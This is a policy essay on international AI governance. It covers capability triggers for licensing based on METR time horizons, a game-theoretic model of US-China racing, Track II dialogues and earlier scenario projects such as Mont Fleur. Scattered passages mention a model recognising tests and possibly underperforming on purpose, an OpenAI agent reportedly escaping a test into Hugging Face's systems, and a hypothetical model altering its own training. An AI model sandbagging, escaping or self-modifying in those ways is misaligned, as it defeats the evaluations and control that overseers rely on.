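If the danger level were set at 160 hours, the model would be either well below it or far above it, depending on the scoring rule. METR considers none of these figures robust, and relied on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That judgement is sensible for researchers but a poor basis for a trigger, because a government that wanted to avoid licensing could choose the lowest figure and its rival could choose the highest. An agreement would need to specify the scoring rule as well as the threshold.

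METR also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. If a model recognises a test and performs worse on purpose, a trigger may come too late. Developers would have a reason to tolerate this if a high score meant they needed a licence.

### Which abilities count

Success on tidy software tasks may be a poor guide to performance on other work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions that a new employee could follow and results that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that the best models should have been able to complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

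So a 10-hour trigger that required 80% reliability would have fired according to the projection but not according to either company. The comparison is not entirely fair to METR, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI capability. Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible. But the gap is so large that governments would have to specify the type of work as well as its length.

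Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the November update included tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential.

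The right signpost therefore depends on the danger. An attacker can see at once whether a break-in worked, so checkable tasks may be a fairly good guide to the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They are a worse guide to whether AI could take over AI research, where somebody has to decide which questions are worth studying. A government that used the same task length as its signpost for both might act too late on cyberattacks and too early on automated research.

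### A trigger for several countries

Governments could reduce the effect of any one faulty measurement by combining several. Suppose three signposts each have an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm on a safe one. Governments that act when at least two of the three give a warning would detect about 90% of dangerous models and have false alarms for about 3% of safe ones. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. A model that cheats on one test will probably cheat on others, so at least one signpost should come from outside the laboratory, such as the number of serious AI-assisted attacks on hospitals.

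The governments also have to trust whoever does the measuring. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR did not change any conclusions as a result, but it points out that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A foreign government would have even more reason to be cautious. If governments agreed on a common trigger, the testers would need the right to report results to every party without the developer's permission.

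Even governments that agree on the danger level and the measurements may need different triggers, because some act faster than others. Suppose one country needs six months to introduce licensing and another needs 18. With a danger level of 160 hours and a doubling time of three months, the faster country should begin at 40 hours and the slower one at 2.5 hours. A shared trigger of 40 hours would make the slower country finish a year too late, while one of 2.5 hours would lead the faster country to impose licences on its companies a year before it had to.

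The two countries could instead agree on the level of AI capability by which both must be ready, and let each choose when to start. The slower country could also pass its licensing law now and leave it inactive until AI reaches the trigger. If passing the law early cut that country's remaining lead time to six months, both countries could use a trigger of 40 hours, about the level reported for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026.

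## What a joint workshop can change between governments

Two governments can agree on every measurement of AI and still adopt different rules. They may hold different beliefs, for example about how likely an advanced system is to escape human control. They may have different values, if one accepts more danger in return for economic growth. Or their interests may conflict, because each would gain by going ahead while the other holds back. Many disputes have all three causes, but a day of discussion is far more likely to change people's beliefs than their country's interests.

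### When a change of belief is enough

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards a more powerful kind of AI or to restrain their developers. A country that races gains 3 at the other's expense. Each country that races also adds a probability *p* of an accident that costs both of them 10. If both race, their gains cancel out but the dangers add up. One country can expect these results:

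| | The other country shows restraint | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 0 | −3 − 10*p* |
| **Racing** | 3 − 10*p* | −20*p* |

If the other country shows restraint, racing is the better choice when 3 − 10*p* is above 0. If the other country races, racing is the better choice when −20*p* is above −3 − 10*p*. Both conditions hold when *p* is below 0.3. Each government then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When *p* is above 0.3, restraint is the better choice whatever the other does.

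| Probability of an accident per racer | Race alone | Both show restraint | Both race | Show restraint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −4 | −5 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 0 | −8 | −7 |

If both governments start at 0.1 and the evidence at a workshop moves them to 0.4, they will stop racing without a treaty. But if one starts at 0.1 and the other at 0.25, and they settle on 0.2, both will go on racing, even though the organisers can report complete agreement about the danger.

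When *p* is 0.2, a country that breaks a promise of restraint gains 1, so the governments need a way to verify and enforce the promise. If inspectors have an even chance of catching a country that races, the penalty has to be greater than 2. The governments could also make winning less valuable. Racing is worthwhile when *p* is below the gain divided by the loss, so if sharing the benefits of AI cut the gain from 3 to 1.5, the threshold would fall to 0.15 and restraint would be the better choice at 0.2. The guarantee of autonomy that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising favoured might work this way, because the losing side would have less to fear.

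A government's values affect how large a loss it considers an accident to be. A government that counts the same accident as a loss of 20 also has a threshold of 0.15. At 0.2, it would choose restraint, while a government that counts the loss as 10 would race.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Repeated rounds, the chance of a pre-emptive strike and weapons that promise a decisive advantage all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear when the model includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

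The simple example also assumes that two accidents would do twice as much harm as one. If the accident is a catastrophe that can happen only once, the probability that at least one of two independent dangers causes it is 2*p* − *p*². If *p* is 0.4, a country whose rival races loses 6.4 by racing and 7 by showing restraint, so it races too, but it does better to show restraint if its rival does. Each government therefore has to judge the other's intentions as well as the danger, and should choose restraint if it thinks the other is at least 37.5% likely to do so. In a joint workshop, each delegation can watch the other reach its conclusions, which was impossible in the separate exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

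A facilitator can look for the cause of a dispute by asking each delegation privately whether it would choose another policy if it accepted the other side's estimate of the danger. If it would, the dispute is at least partly about beliefs. If a delegation would restrain its companies only when certain that the other country was doing the same, it has a conflict of interests with that country and needs verification. If neither assumption would change a delegation's policy, the governments probably value the outcomes differently. Delegates may not answer honestly, especially if they expect to negotiate later.

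### Scenarios in the unofficial US-Chinese talks

Experts and former officials from rival countries often meet in unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track II (Track I is talks between governments). Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described an informal network of such dialogues on AI at think tanks and universities. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have held one of these dialogues since October 2019 and have made considerable use of scenarios in it. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

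Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) records a public event at which several participants explained their methods. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who wrote many of the scenarios, began with simple hypothetical cases to get people away from their prepared positions. The subjects included disinformation, the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon, and the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The Americans and the Chinese each presented some of the scenarios. When the groups later met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and looked for ways to stop an AI system's mistake from escalating a conventional war.

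Schneider kept the scenarios from revealing whether the accident was American or Chinese. Leaving out the country gives participants less reason to defend their own side. In Ottawa, where the organisers named the country, the group discussing a Chinese superintelligence found no benefits. Schneider also learned which dangers each side took most seriously from the topics it proposed, and the two sides' choices sometimes differed.

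A limitation of this method is that when a scenario starts with an accident neither country wants, their interests largely coincide from the start. Schneider says the teams could have played games about competition but instead used the games to find shared dangers. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalls that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed the need for human control. The players' agreement tells us little about whether their governments would give up a military advantage. In terms of the example, the players discussed the accident that makes both sides lose 10 but not the 3 that one side can win from the other.

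The talks also revealed different beliefs about AGI. Ryan Hass of Brookings had the impression that the Chinese participants were more sceptical about when, or whether, it would arrive. Lu did not expect the current technical approach to lead to AGI, while Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, said that Chinese experts disagreed fiercely among themselves. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that by September 2026 the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai were discussing AGI in public. Technical progress probably contributed more to this than any dialogue did.

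Nobody seems to have measured the participants' beliefs before and after the games. The evidence comes from people who helped run the talks, speaking at an event that the head of the foundation funding the talks helped open. Xiao believes the dialogue built understanding and trust among the experts, but says tension between the two countries limited its progress.

### Common terms and lists of dangers

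The Brookings and Tsinghua teams found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so they began a glossary. By February 2024 they were discussing its first six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared the definitions that the two governments had already published rather than trying to write joint ones. Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese team, says they tried to understand why the two sides defined "meaningful human control" differently. Even without an agreed definition, a government that knows what its rival means by a term is less likely to misread a promise that uses it.

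Scenarios can make such comparisons more exact. Suppose an AI system selects a target and an officer has ten seconds to approve it. Two delegations that both support "human control" may disagree about whether this counts.

The governments still use different terms. In September 2026 they announced an official dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", because President Trump dislikes the term "AI", while the Chinese government wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference is harmless if everyone knows that the two terms mean the same thing, but an official who took the American term literally might not report an ordinary AI accident.

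A shared list of dangers can influence policy more directly. Before the first rounds of the dialogue, each side wrote memos about how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, thinks the memos were among the most useful parts of the talks. If each side believes that the other doesn't understand these failures and will neglect safety, it has a reason to do the same. Meserole says the memos helped participants rebut that argument at home. This is the clearest account of a workshop technique changing beliefs about the other side, and it fits the version of the example in which each country's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. But Meserole doesn't name any decision that either government made differently because of the memos.

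For the official talks, Xiao recommends the three categories of risk in the International AI Safety Report, listing them as misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. But the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the first category simply "malicious use" and mentions groups associated with states that use AI in cyber operations. Xiao's narrower version is easier for both governments to accept because it leaves out their own hackers, the danger that divides them most.

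Larger meetings can produce such lists too. In December 2025, 140 people met in London for the Athens Roundtable, which the non-profit The Future Society organised with the OECD and UNESCO. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) reports that participants discussed "red lines" for weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons, offensive cyber abilities, AI control of critical infrastructure, and large-scale manipulation. They also discussed using incident reports, much like signposts, to tell whether AI was approaching one of these lines. The report does not claim that everyone endorsed the list, and the participants could not commit their governments to it.

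### Policies both sides can accept

The best-known result associated with the unofficial talks is the principle that people, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had agreed on it by April 2024, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed it when they met in Peru that November. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, said the group was proud of this. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, attributed the leaders' progress to the glossary.

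The order of events fits these accounts but doesn't prove them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* gives a more modest explanation, that each government already wanted to keep people in control for its own reasons and they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. The experts may have helped the governments notice the overlap and feel safe announcing it.

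In the example, this corresponds to a probability above 0.3. A government that thinks letting AI launch nuclear weapons is too dangerous will forbid it even if its rival doesn't. Agreements like this need no inspectors, and a workshop is a good place to find them because participants can ask whether their own country would want each proposed policy even if the other country cheated.

Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, suggests inviting the United Kingdom, France and Russia to make the same nuclear pledge. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and recommends breaking conflict scenarios into steps to find where AI creates a specific danger. Two governments that reject a complete ban might still agree to keep AI out of one of those steps.

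Xiao proposes voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and of infrastructure that both countries would protect. Governments would find these lists harder to keep to, because a state can gain a lot from being able to shut down a rival's power grid. Lu points out that governments spent years on rules for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but could not easily verify whether anyone followed them, and ended up accusing one another. Lu thinks the technical side of AI safety offers more common ground. This is plausible for accidents, which nobody wants, but not for cyberattacks that a government orders.

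In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would cover far more than nuclear launches, but it could require very little if an officer who glances at a screen counts as involved.

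### Personal contacts and draft text

Meserole also credits the dinners and private conversations at the early meetings. The participants already knew one another when the pandemic forced them online. They published nothing about their talks for the first few years, and both institutions kept their teams fairly stable. Such contacts help people speak openly and ask what a puzzling statement means.

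Experts who trust each other cannot act for their governments. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first official dialogue on AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes unofficial talks that experts from both countries held at about the same time. Hass, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), calls the official meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. Sun describes it as a cautious but meaningful step. If Hass is right, nearly five years of contact between experts had not been enough to prepare the officials for each other.

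Xiao observes that companies and universities have much of the knowledge about AI while governments have the authority, and suggests that agencies in both countries name emergency contacts for AI incidents. Xiao cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source Chinese model helped contain it. In a more serious incident, an official would need to know whom to call and what to say. The two governments could rehearse this with a short tabletop exercise and measure how long a message takes to reach someone who can act on it.

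Draft text gives officials something they can use after the meeting. In October 2025, American and Chinese former officials and experts spent four days in Beijing discussing the digital economy, including AI and semiconductors. Their discussions were off the record, but they published recommendations in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents the perspectives of an American and a Chinese author separately. Officials can adopt a joint text more easily, but the remaining differences are easier to see in separate texts.

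David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, argues that governments rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion or 50-page studies. They can take what they like from an unofficial text and deny any connection to the rest. This makes bold ideas easier to include, but also easy for governments to ignore. The nuclear principle, the most prominent case of leaders later endorsing something the experts had agreed on, fits into one sentence.

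### What can go wrong

A delegate who explains how a ministry would respond to an attack on the power grid also helps a rival plan one. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, July 2026) reported that former American officials valued the renewed talks partly for what the United States could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read the same report, and may respond by sending people who know little or say little. Organisers can reduce the danger by using fictional countries and public information, but participants then learn less about how the real governments would respond.

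**Strategic misstatement.** In the example, if both governments put the probability of an accident at 0.1, they both race and each gets −2. If one privately keeps that estimate but persuades the other that the probability is 0.4, the other stops and the deceiver gets 2. An honest government also wants its rival to believe in the danger. If it believes the probability is 0.4 and stops, it gets −7 if the rival races and 0 if the rival stops too. Honest and deceptive governments therefore have reason to give the same warning, and the rival cannot tell them apart from the warning alone. Sharing a test that the rival can run on its own AI systems would be more convincing.

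**Hardened suspicion.** A workshop can also make governments more afraid of each other, sometimes with good reason. If one team in a game quickly chooses a pre-emptive strike, the other may leave convinced that the first team's real government would do the same. Political events between meetings can have a larger effect. Xiao describes distrust growing in 2026, when the United States was considering security reviews of Chinese models and Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported a backdoor in it. Relations might have been worse without the unofficial talks, so this distrust does not show that the talks failed. But some researchers now have to consider whether taking part could make it harder to travel or work together.

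**False consensus.** As with the translations of "AI safety", delegations may endorse the same phrase, such as "human control", and mean different things by it. Organisers could give them ten borderline cases and ask each delegation to write down separately which ones count as human control. If the answers match in nine cases, the delegations largely agree and can discuss the tenth. If they match in only five, the delegations disagree about what the phrase means. Experts who have attended friendly meetings for years may also be more willing to compromise than the officials who make policy, so their governments may not accept what they agree.

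### Where governments could use the results

By late 2026, several official processes could take up the results of a joint workshop, though few of them used scenarios:

| Process | What a workshop could contribute | Use of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OECD work on AI | Common definitions, possible futures | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | Evidence about how AI could develop | Yes, to 2030 |
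| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Explanations of why experts disagree; definitions of harm | None mentioned in a summary of plans from February 2026 |
| US-China AI dialogue | Rehearsals of the incident channel | None mentioned in the announcements |
| Manchester Compact | Tests of what each principle requires | None mentioned in the announcement |

The OECD is the easiest place to start. Perset and colleagues recommend making strategic foresight, including scenarios, a regular part of AI governance, and the organisation has an Expert Group on AI Futures. The OECD's definition of an AI system has spread far beyond its members. But China isn't a member, so the OECD alone cannot settle anything between the two leading AI powers.

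The report by Bengio and colleagues uses OECD research and forecasts to describe three possibilities for 2030, in which AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates dramatically. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that advised them. The published list includes China but not the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the text, but no leading Chinese developer did. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a workshop could add evidence about possible futures to it but not a treaty proposal, which limits the workshop's use to disputes about beliefs.

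The United Nations has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises a meeting where diplomats and experts discussed how the two should work. They wanted the panel to state disagreements openly and explain the assumptions behind them, which a good set of scenarios also does. For the Global Dialogue, they noted a lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods. The Dialogue's co-chairs also wanted to avoid sessions made up only of speeches. A scenario exercise would suit that aim, and countries that develop little AI could help write the scenarios. The exercise would probably need regional rounds, since one workshop cannot represent every UN member state.

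The official US-China dialogue includes the two countries that matter most in a race. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. American officials had announced plans for an incident line, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Both governments then confirmed the dialogue and the line. The White House wanted the next meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and Xinhua gave the same month (*Urgent*, 2026).

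The incident line is a promising subject for a joint exercise because the governments have to decide what counts as an incident, who makes the call and how much to reveal. They could begin with an accident that threatens both countries, then try one that the country where it happens has a reason to keep quiet about. At least one Chinese expert has proposed joint or parallel scenario exercises for the two countries. Such a narrow project may also be easier to agree on than global rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety.

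Britain is attempting a broader agreement. It will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The plan has four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

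- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It helped write the British scenarios of 2026, so it already has material for a workshop. However, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, mentions a very tight timetable, as well as American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies.

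Most governments could accept these principles as general statements, so a workshop would be more useful for testing what the principles require. Suppose a company discovers that its model has been changing its own training without permission, and stops it within two hours. Each delegation could separately write down whether the company must report this, to which governments and by when, and then whether foreign experts may inspect the model. Countries are likely to disagree most about inspections, which could expose commercial and military secrets. But if countries still gain by racing, as they do at 0.2 in the example, they will need inspections or something similar to check that the others are keeping their promises.

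## What earlier scenario processes achieved

The AI workshops and talks of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to show whether scenarios help opponents reach lasting agreements, but some older processes have had decades to show results. South Africans wrote scenarios while they negotiated the end of apartheid, and Colombians wrote them during a civil war. Climate researchers built a common set of scenarios for the whole world, and agricultural researchers took scenarios to ministries that were revising national plans.

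### Mont Fleur

In 1991, a German foundation offered the South African economist Pieter le Roux money for a conference on the country's future. Nelson Mandela had left prison the year before, and the first election open to all races was still almost three years away. According to Dale Williams on the South African site Thought Leader, le Roux expected conference delegates to repeat their usual positions, so he organised a scenario exercise instead. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner from Shell, facilitated it.

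Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) reprints the results with a later introduction by Kahane. The 22 participants met for three workshops of three days each at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Stellenbosch, and worked as follows:

1. They collected 30 stories about the next ten years, including revolutions, right-wing revolts and free-market utopias.
2. They dropped stories that were implausible or inconsistent, such as one in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate South Africa. Nine survived.
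3. By the end of the second workshop they had reduced the nine to four. They did research and consulted other people between meetings.
4. After the third workshop, in March 1992, they published a newspaper supplement and a 30-minute video, and presented the scenarios to more than 50 groups.

| Scenario | What happens | Whom it warned |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | The government avoids a negotiated settlement and stays unrepresentative | The governing National Party and its business allies |
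| Lame Duck | A settlement is reached, but the new government is too constrained to act | Negotiators who wanted many vetoes |
| Icarus | A popular government overspends, and the economy collapses | The left |
| Flight of the Flamingos | Sound policies lead to slow but lasting growth that benefits everyone | Nobody |

All four Mont Fleur scenarios depended on what South Africans did. Galer (2004), in *Scenarios of change in South Africa*, points out that a company's scenarios usually describe conditions it cannot control, while a nation's scenarios can include the nation's own choices. The British AI scenarios are "policy off", but the Mont Fleur team used three of its scenarios to show where particular policies would lead. Organisers of a joint AI workshop could likewise write one scenario for each strategy that a delegation favours.

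The participants agreed that armed revolution, continued minority rule, tightly restricted majority rule and socialism would all fail under the conditions of the time. They did not agree on a programme. Some hoped that Flamingos would prepare the way for socialism, and others for a freer market. They agreed that too much social spending could turn Flamingos into Icarus, but could not say how much would be too much.

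The published list of participants includes no National Party politician, although the scenarios are often described as the work of political enemies. It includes several ANC leaders, an economist from the more radical Pan Africanist Congress, trade unionists, academics and businesspeople. The newspaper supplement calls the group left of centre. The National Party, which was then in government, heard about the scenarios in briefings, after which its leader, F. W. de Klerk, reportedly said, "I am not an Ostrich." The Inkatha Freedom Party, an important opponent of the ANC, did not take part, which Kahane regrets.

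### Did Mont Fleur change South African policy?

The best evidence that the workshops had an effect concerns economic policy. Trevor Manuel, who headed the ANC's economic planning department, later became finance minister. Tito Mboweni, an economist in the same department, became governor of the central bank in 1999 and promised in his inaugural address that "we are not Icarus". Williams also reports that Manuel told Kahane the government's later programme of budget discipline did not come directly from Mont Fleur, but a fair amount of it went back to the workshops.

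A different meeting may have mattered as much. When the team presented its work to some cabinet ministers in 1992, the economics minister, Derek Keys, showed slides about the state of the economy that he happened to have in his car. The team learned that the country was far poorer than they had believed. Manuel discussed the figures with Mandela, who told a newspaper the following week that he feared the economy would be destroyed before a democratic government took over. In this account, people changed their minds because of the minister's figures, but Keys showed them because of the scenario briefing. Manuel also recalled that the team had been trying to understand Icarus at the time, so the scenarios may have led the ANC economists to ask a question that they could then answer with the figures.

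ANC leaders had also begun to shift on economic policy before the Mont Fleur meetings. Freund describes a 1986 meeting in Zambia with the chairman of the mining company Anglo American, and a 1989 meeting in Switzerland where Mboweni met officials from the South African finance ministry. ANC documents from before 1990 already show a willingness to adopt moderate economic policies.

Mont Fleur was one of several scenario projects. Anglo American presented its "High Road" and "Low Road" scenarios to between 25,000 and 30,000 people in the 1980s, and two financial companies, Nedcor and Old Mutual, presented theirs to more than 45,000 in 1991 and 1992. Like Mont Fleur, the company scenarios warned against populist spending. Because the three projects gave similar advice to overlapping audiences, nobody can separate their effects.

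Mont Fleur's harshest critics accept that the scenarios had an effect, but object to it. Bond's *Social Contract Scenarios* calls Mont Fleur a contest "rigged from the start" and argues that its real target was the ANC's principle of "Growth through Redistribution". In Bond's view, scenario planning drew political leaders and once-radical economists into a narrow consensus and left dissidents out. Africa Is Country's *The future of white South Africa* (2014) similarly describes Mont Fleur as a parallel track to the negotiations, where businesspeople could influence the ANC in comfortable surroundings.

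The scenarios give this criticism some support. Three of the four end badly, and in the only one with a rapid increase in social spending, the economy collapses. The team had examples from Latin America to justify this, but it gave readers no scenario for testing the idea that redistribution could cause growth. But the left-wing participants were not simply giving in. Rob Davies, an academic on the team, argued that the gains in Flamingos could gradually create better conditions for socialism. If an AI workshop produced three scenarios that ended in disaster and one in which a treaty succeeded, any government that disliked the treaty could raise Bond's objection.

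In a study for the United Nations Development Programme, researchers wrote that Mont Fleur, a South African scenario project, could be called "a spectacular success". Galer, who had worked as a scenario planner in industry, notes that they relied mainly on interviews with participants. Galer leaves open whether the South African projects helped to build a political consensus, and planned further interviews with people the scenarios might have influenced at second or third hand.

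The claims about the political settlement are weaker, and even Kahane says that Mont Fleur did not resolve the crisis. An article in the Mail & Guardian (2007) credits it with "some contribution" to a transition that came closest to the Flamingos scenario. The transition matched that scenario only partly, since Flamingos projected average growth of nearly 5% a year and the economy grew by roughly 3% a year between 1994 and 2002. The workshops probably influenced a few people who soon gained power over the budget, in a direction their party was already moving.

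### Destino Colombia

Kahane then worked in Colombia, where the fighting continued. Juan Manuel Santos, a politician who had heard about Mont Fleur from Mandela, invited him to a meeting in Bogotá in March 1996. Kahane (2016), in *Reos Partners’ Peace Work Recognized by 2016 Nobel Prize Laureate*, recalls that guerrilla commanders joined by radio from a hiding place in the hills. A Communist councillor asked Santos whether he was expected to sit down with a paramilitary leader who had tried to have him killed five times. Santos replied that he was inviting the councillor to prevent a sixth attempt.

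The meeting led to Destino Colombia, a project in which politicians, military officers, guerrillas, paramilitaries, businesspeople, trade unionists, peasants and others met three times in 1997. They wrote four scenarios. In the first, Colombians let their problems grow into chaos. In the second, the government and guerrillas negotiated a compromise. In the third, the government defeated the guerrillas by force. In the fourth, society changed from the bottom up through greater respect and cooperation. Participants disagreed about which was best, so they presented all four to the public as possibilities, in newspapers, on television and at meetings around the country.

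The range of participants was wider than at Mont Fleur, but the war went on. Santos himself later became defence minister and stepped up the fight against the FARC, the largest guerrilla group, according to the Nobel Prize's *Juan Manuel Santos*. This escalation looks much more like the third scenario than the fourth. After becoming president in 2010, Santos made the surprise announcement that he would seek peace, and formal talks with the FARC began in autumn 2012, fifteen years after the workshops.

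Santos has called the 1996 meeting one of the most significant events in Colombia's search for peace, and presented his government's programme as the fulfilment of the fourth scenario. His testimony matters because he started the talks, but he gave it years later, when a story about a long journey towards peace suited him politically. Kahane's firm also had an obvious interest in repeating it. Santos said that the scenarios seemed prophetic, but they covered drift, compromise, war and cooperation, so they would have matched almost any course the country took. The match is therefore weak evidence of their quality and no evidence of their influence.

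*Destino Colombia*, an evaluation from the University of the Andes in Bogotá, is more restrained. It finds that the project built dialogue and trust between people with very different backgrounds and had a decisive effect on individuals, but a smaller effect on public policy. For future projects, it recommends paying attention to how representative the group is, finding national and regional institutional partners, and planning how to spread and follow up the results.

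The difference from South Africa probably has more to do with timing than with the workshops themselves. When the Mont Fleur team published its scenarios, the main parties were already negotiating a constitution and had to decide what kind of government to create. In 1997, the Colombian government and the FARC were not in formal talks where they could have used the results.

### Common scenarios for climate research

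Researchers who study climate change face a problem familiar from AI. If one team assumes a world of 7 billion people in 2100 and another assumes 12 billion, nobody can tell whether their results differ because of the climate or because of the population. In the 2010s, an international group of researchers therefore developed five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which describe how societies might develop over the century. They arranged them by how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changing climate:

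| Pathway | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1: Sustainability | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2: Middle of the Road | Moderately hard | Moderately hard |
| SSP3: Regional Rivalry | Hard | Hard |
| SSP4: Inequality | Easier | Hard |
| SSP5: Fossil-fuelled Development | Hard | Easier |

Building and using them takes several steps:

1. Researchers write a narrative for each pathway.
2. Demographers and economists turn it into projections of population, education, urbanisation and income for each country.
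3. Several teams use computer models of the economy, energy and land use to calculate emissions if governments adopt no new climate policies.
4. The teams add climate policies to the models until the warming effect in 2100 stays below a chosen level.
5. Climate scientists calculate temperatures and rainfall from the emissions, and other researchers study the effects on harvests, health or coasts.

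A label such as SSP1-2.6 combines the social pathway with the warming effect, here 2.6 watts per square metre. Keeping the two separate lets researchers ask how a given amount of warming would affect a poor, divided world and a rich, cooperative one. They can also find combinations that don't seem possible. For instance, no modelling team found a way to keep the warming effect as low as 2.6 in Regional Rivalry.

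The SSPs did what their designers wanted. Thousands of studies use them, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relied on them in its latest full assessment. Governments approve the summaries of these assessments line by line. This is a real achievement at the lower levels of policy coordination.

Governments have not adopted a common climate policy as a result. Under the Paris Agreement, each sets its own target, and the United States has left the agreement twice, although American researchers helped build the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). The SSPs show what would follow from different levels of emissions, but contain no rule for deciding who should make the cuts. An oil exporter and a low-lying island can accept the same projection and still want opposite policies because their interests differ. Each country also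 benefits from the others' cuts whether or not it makes its own.

Even shared scenarios can mislead their users. Many studies treated SSP5-8.5, the climate scenario with the highest emissions, as the world's likely course, although the designers had assigned no probabilities to the pathways. It now looks much less likely, as clean energy has become cheaper.

A shared set of AI scenarios could be useful in the same modest way. If the AI safety institutes of several countries assumed the same pace of AI progress and the same access to models, they could compare their estimates of job losses or cyberattacks. But AI researchers have nothing comparable to the well-tested physics that the climate researchers could use to turn their scenarios into numbers.

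### Scenarios for national farm and climate plans

CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, linked scenarios more closely to decisions. From 2010, its research programme on climate change, agriculture and food security (CCAFS) worked with governments, farmers' organisations and others to write scenarios for regions. The University of Oxford led the work. Researchers then adapted the scenarios to individual countries, where officials used them to test draft plans.

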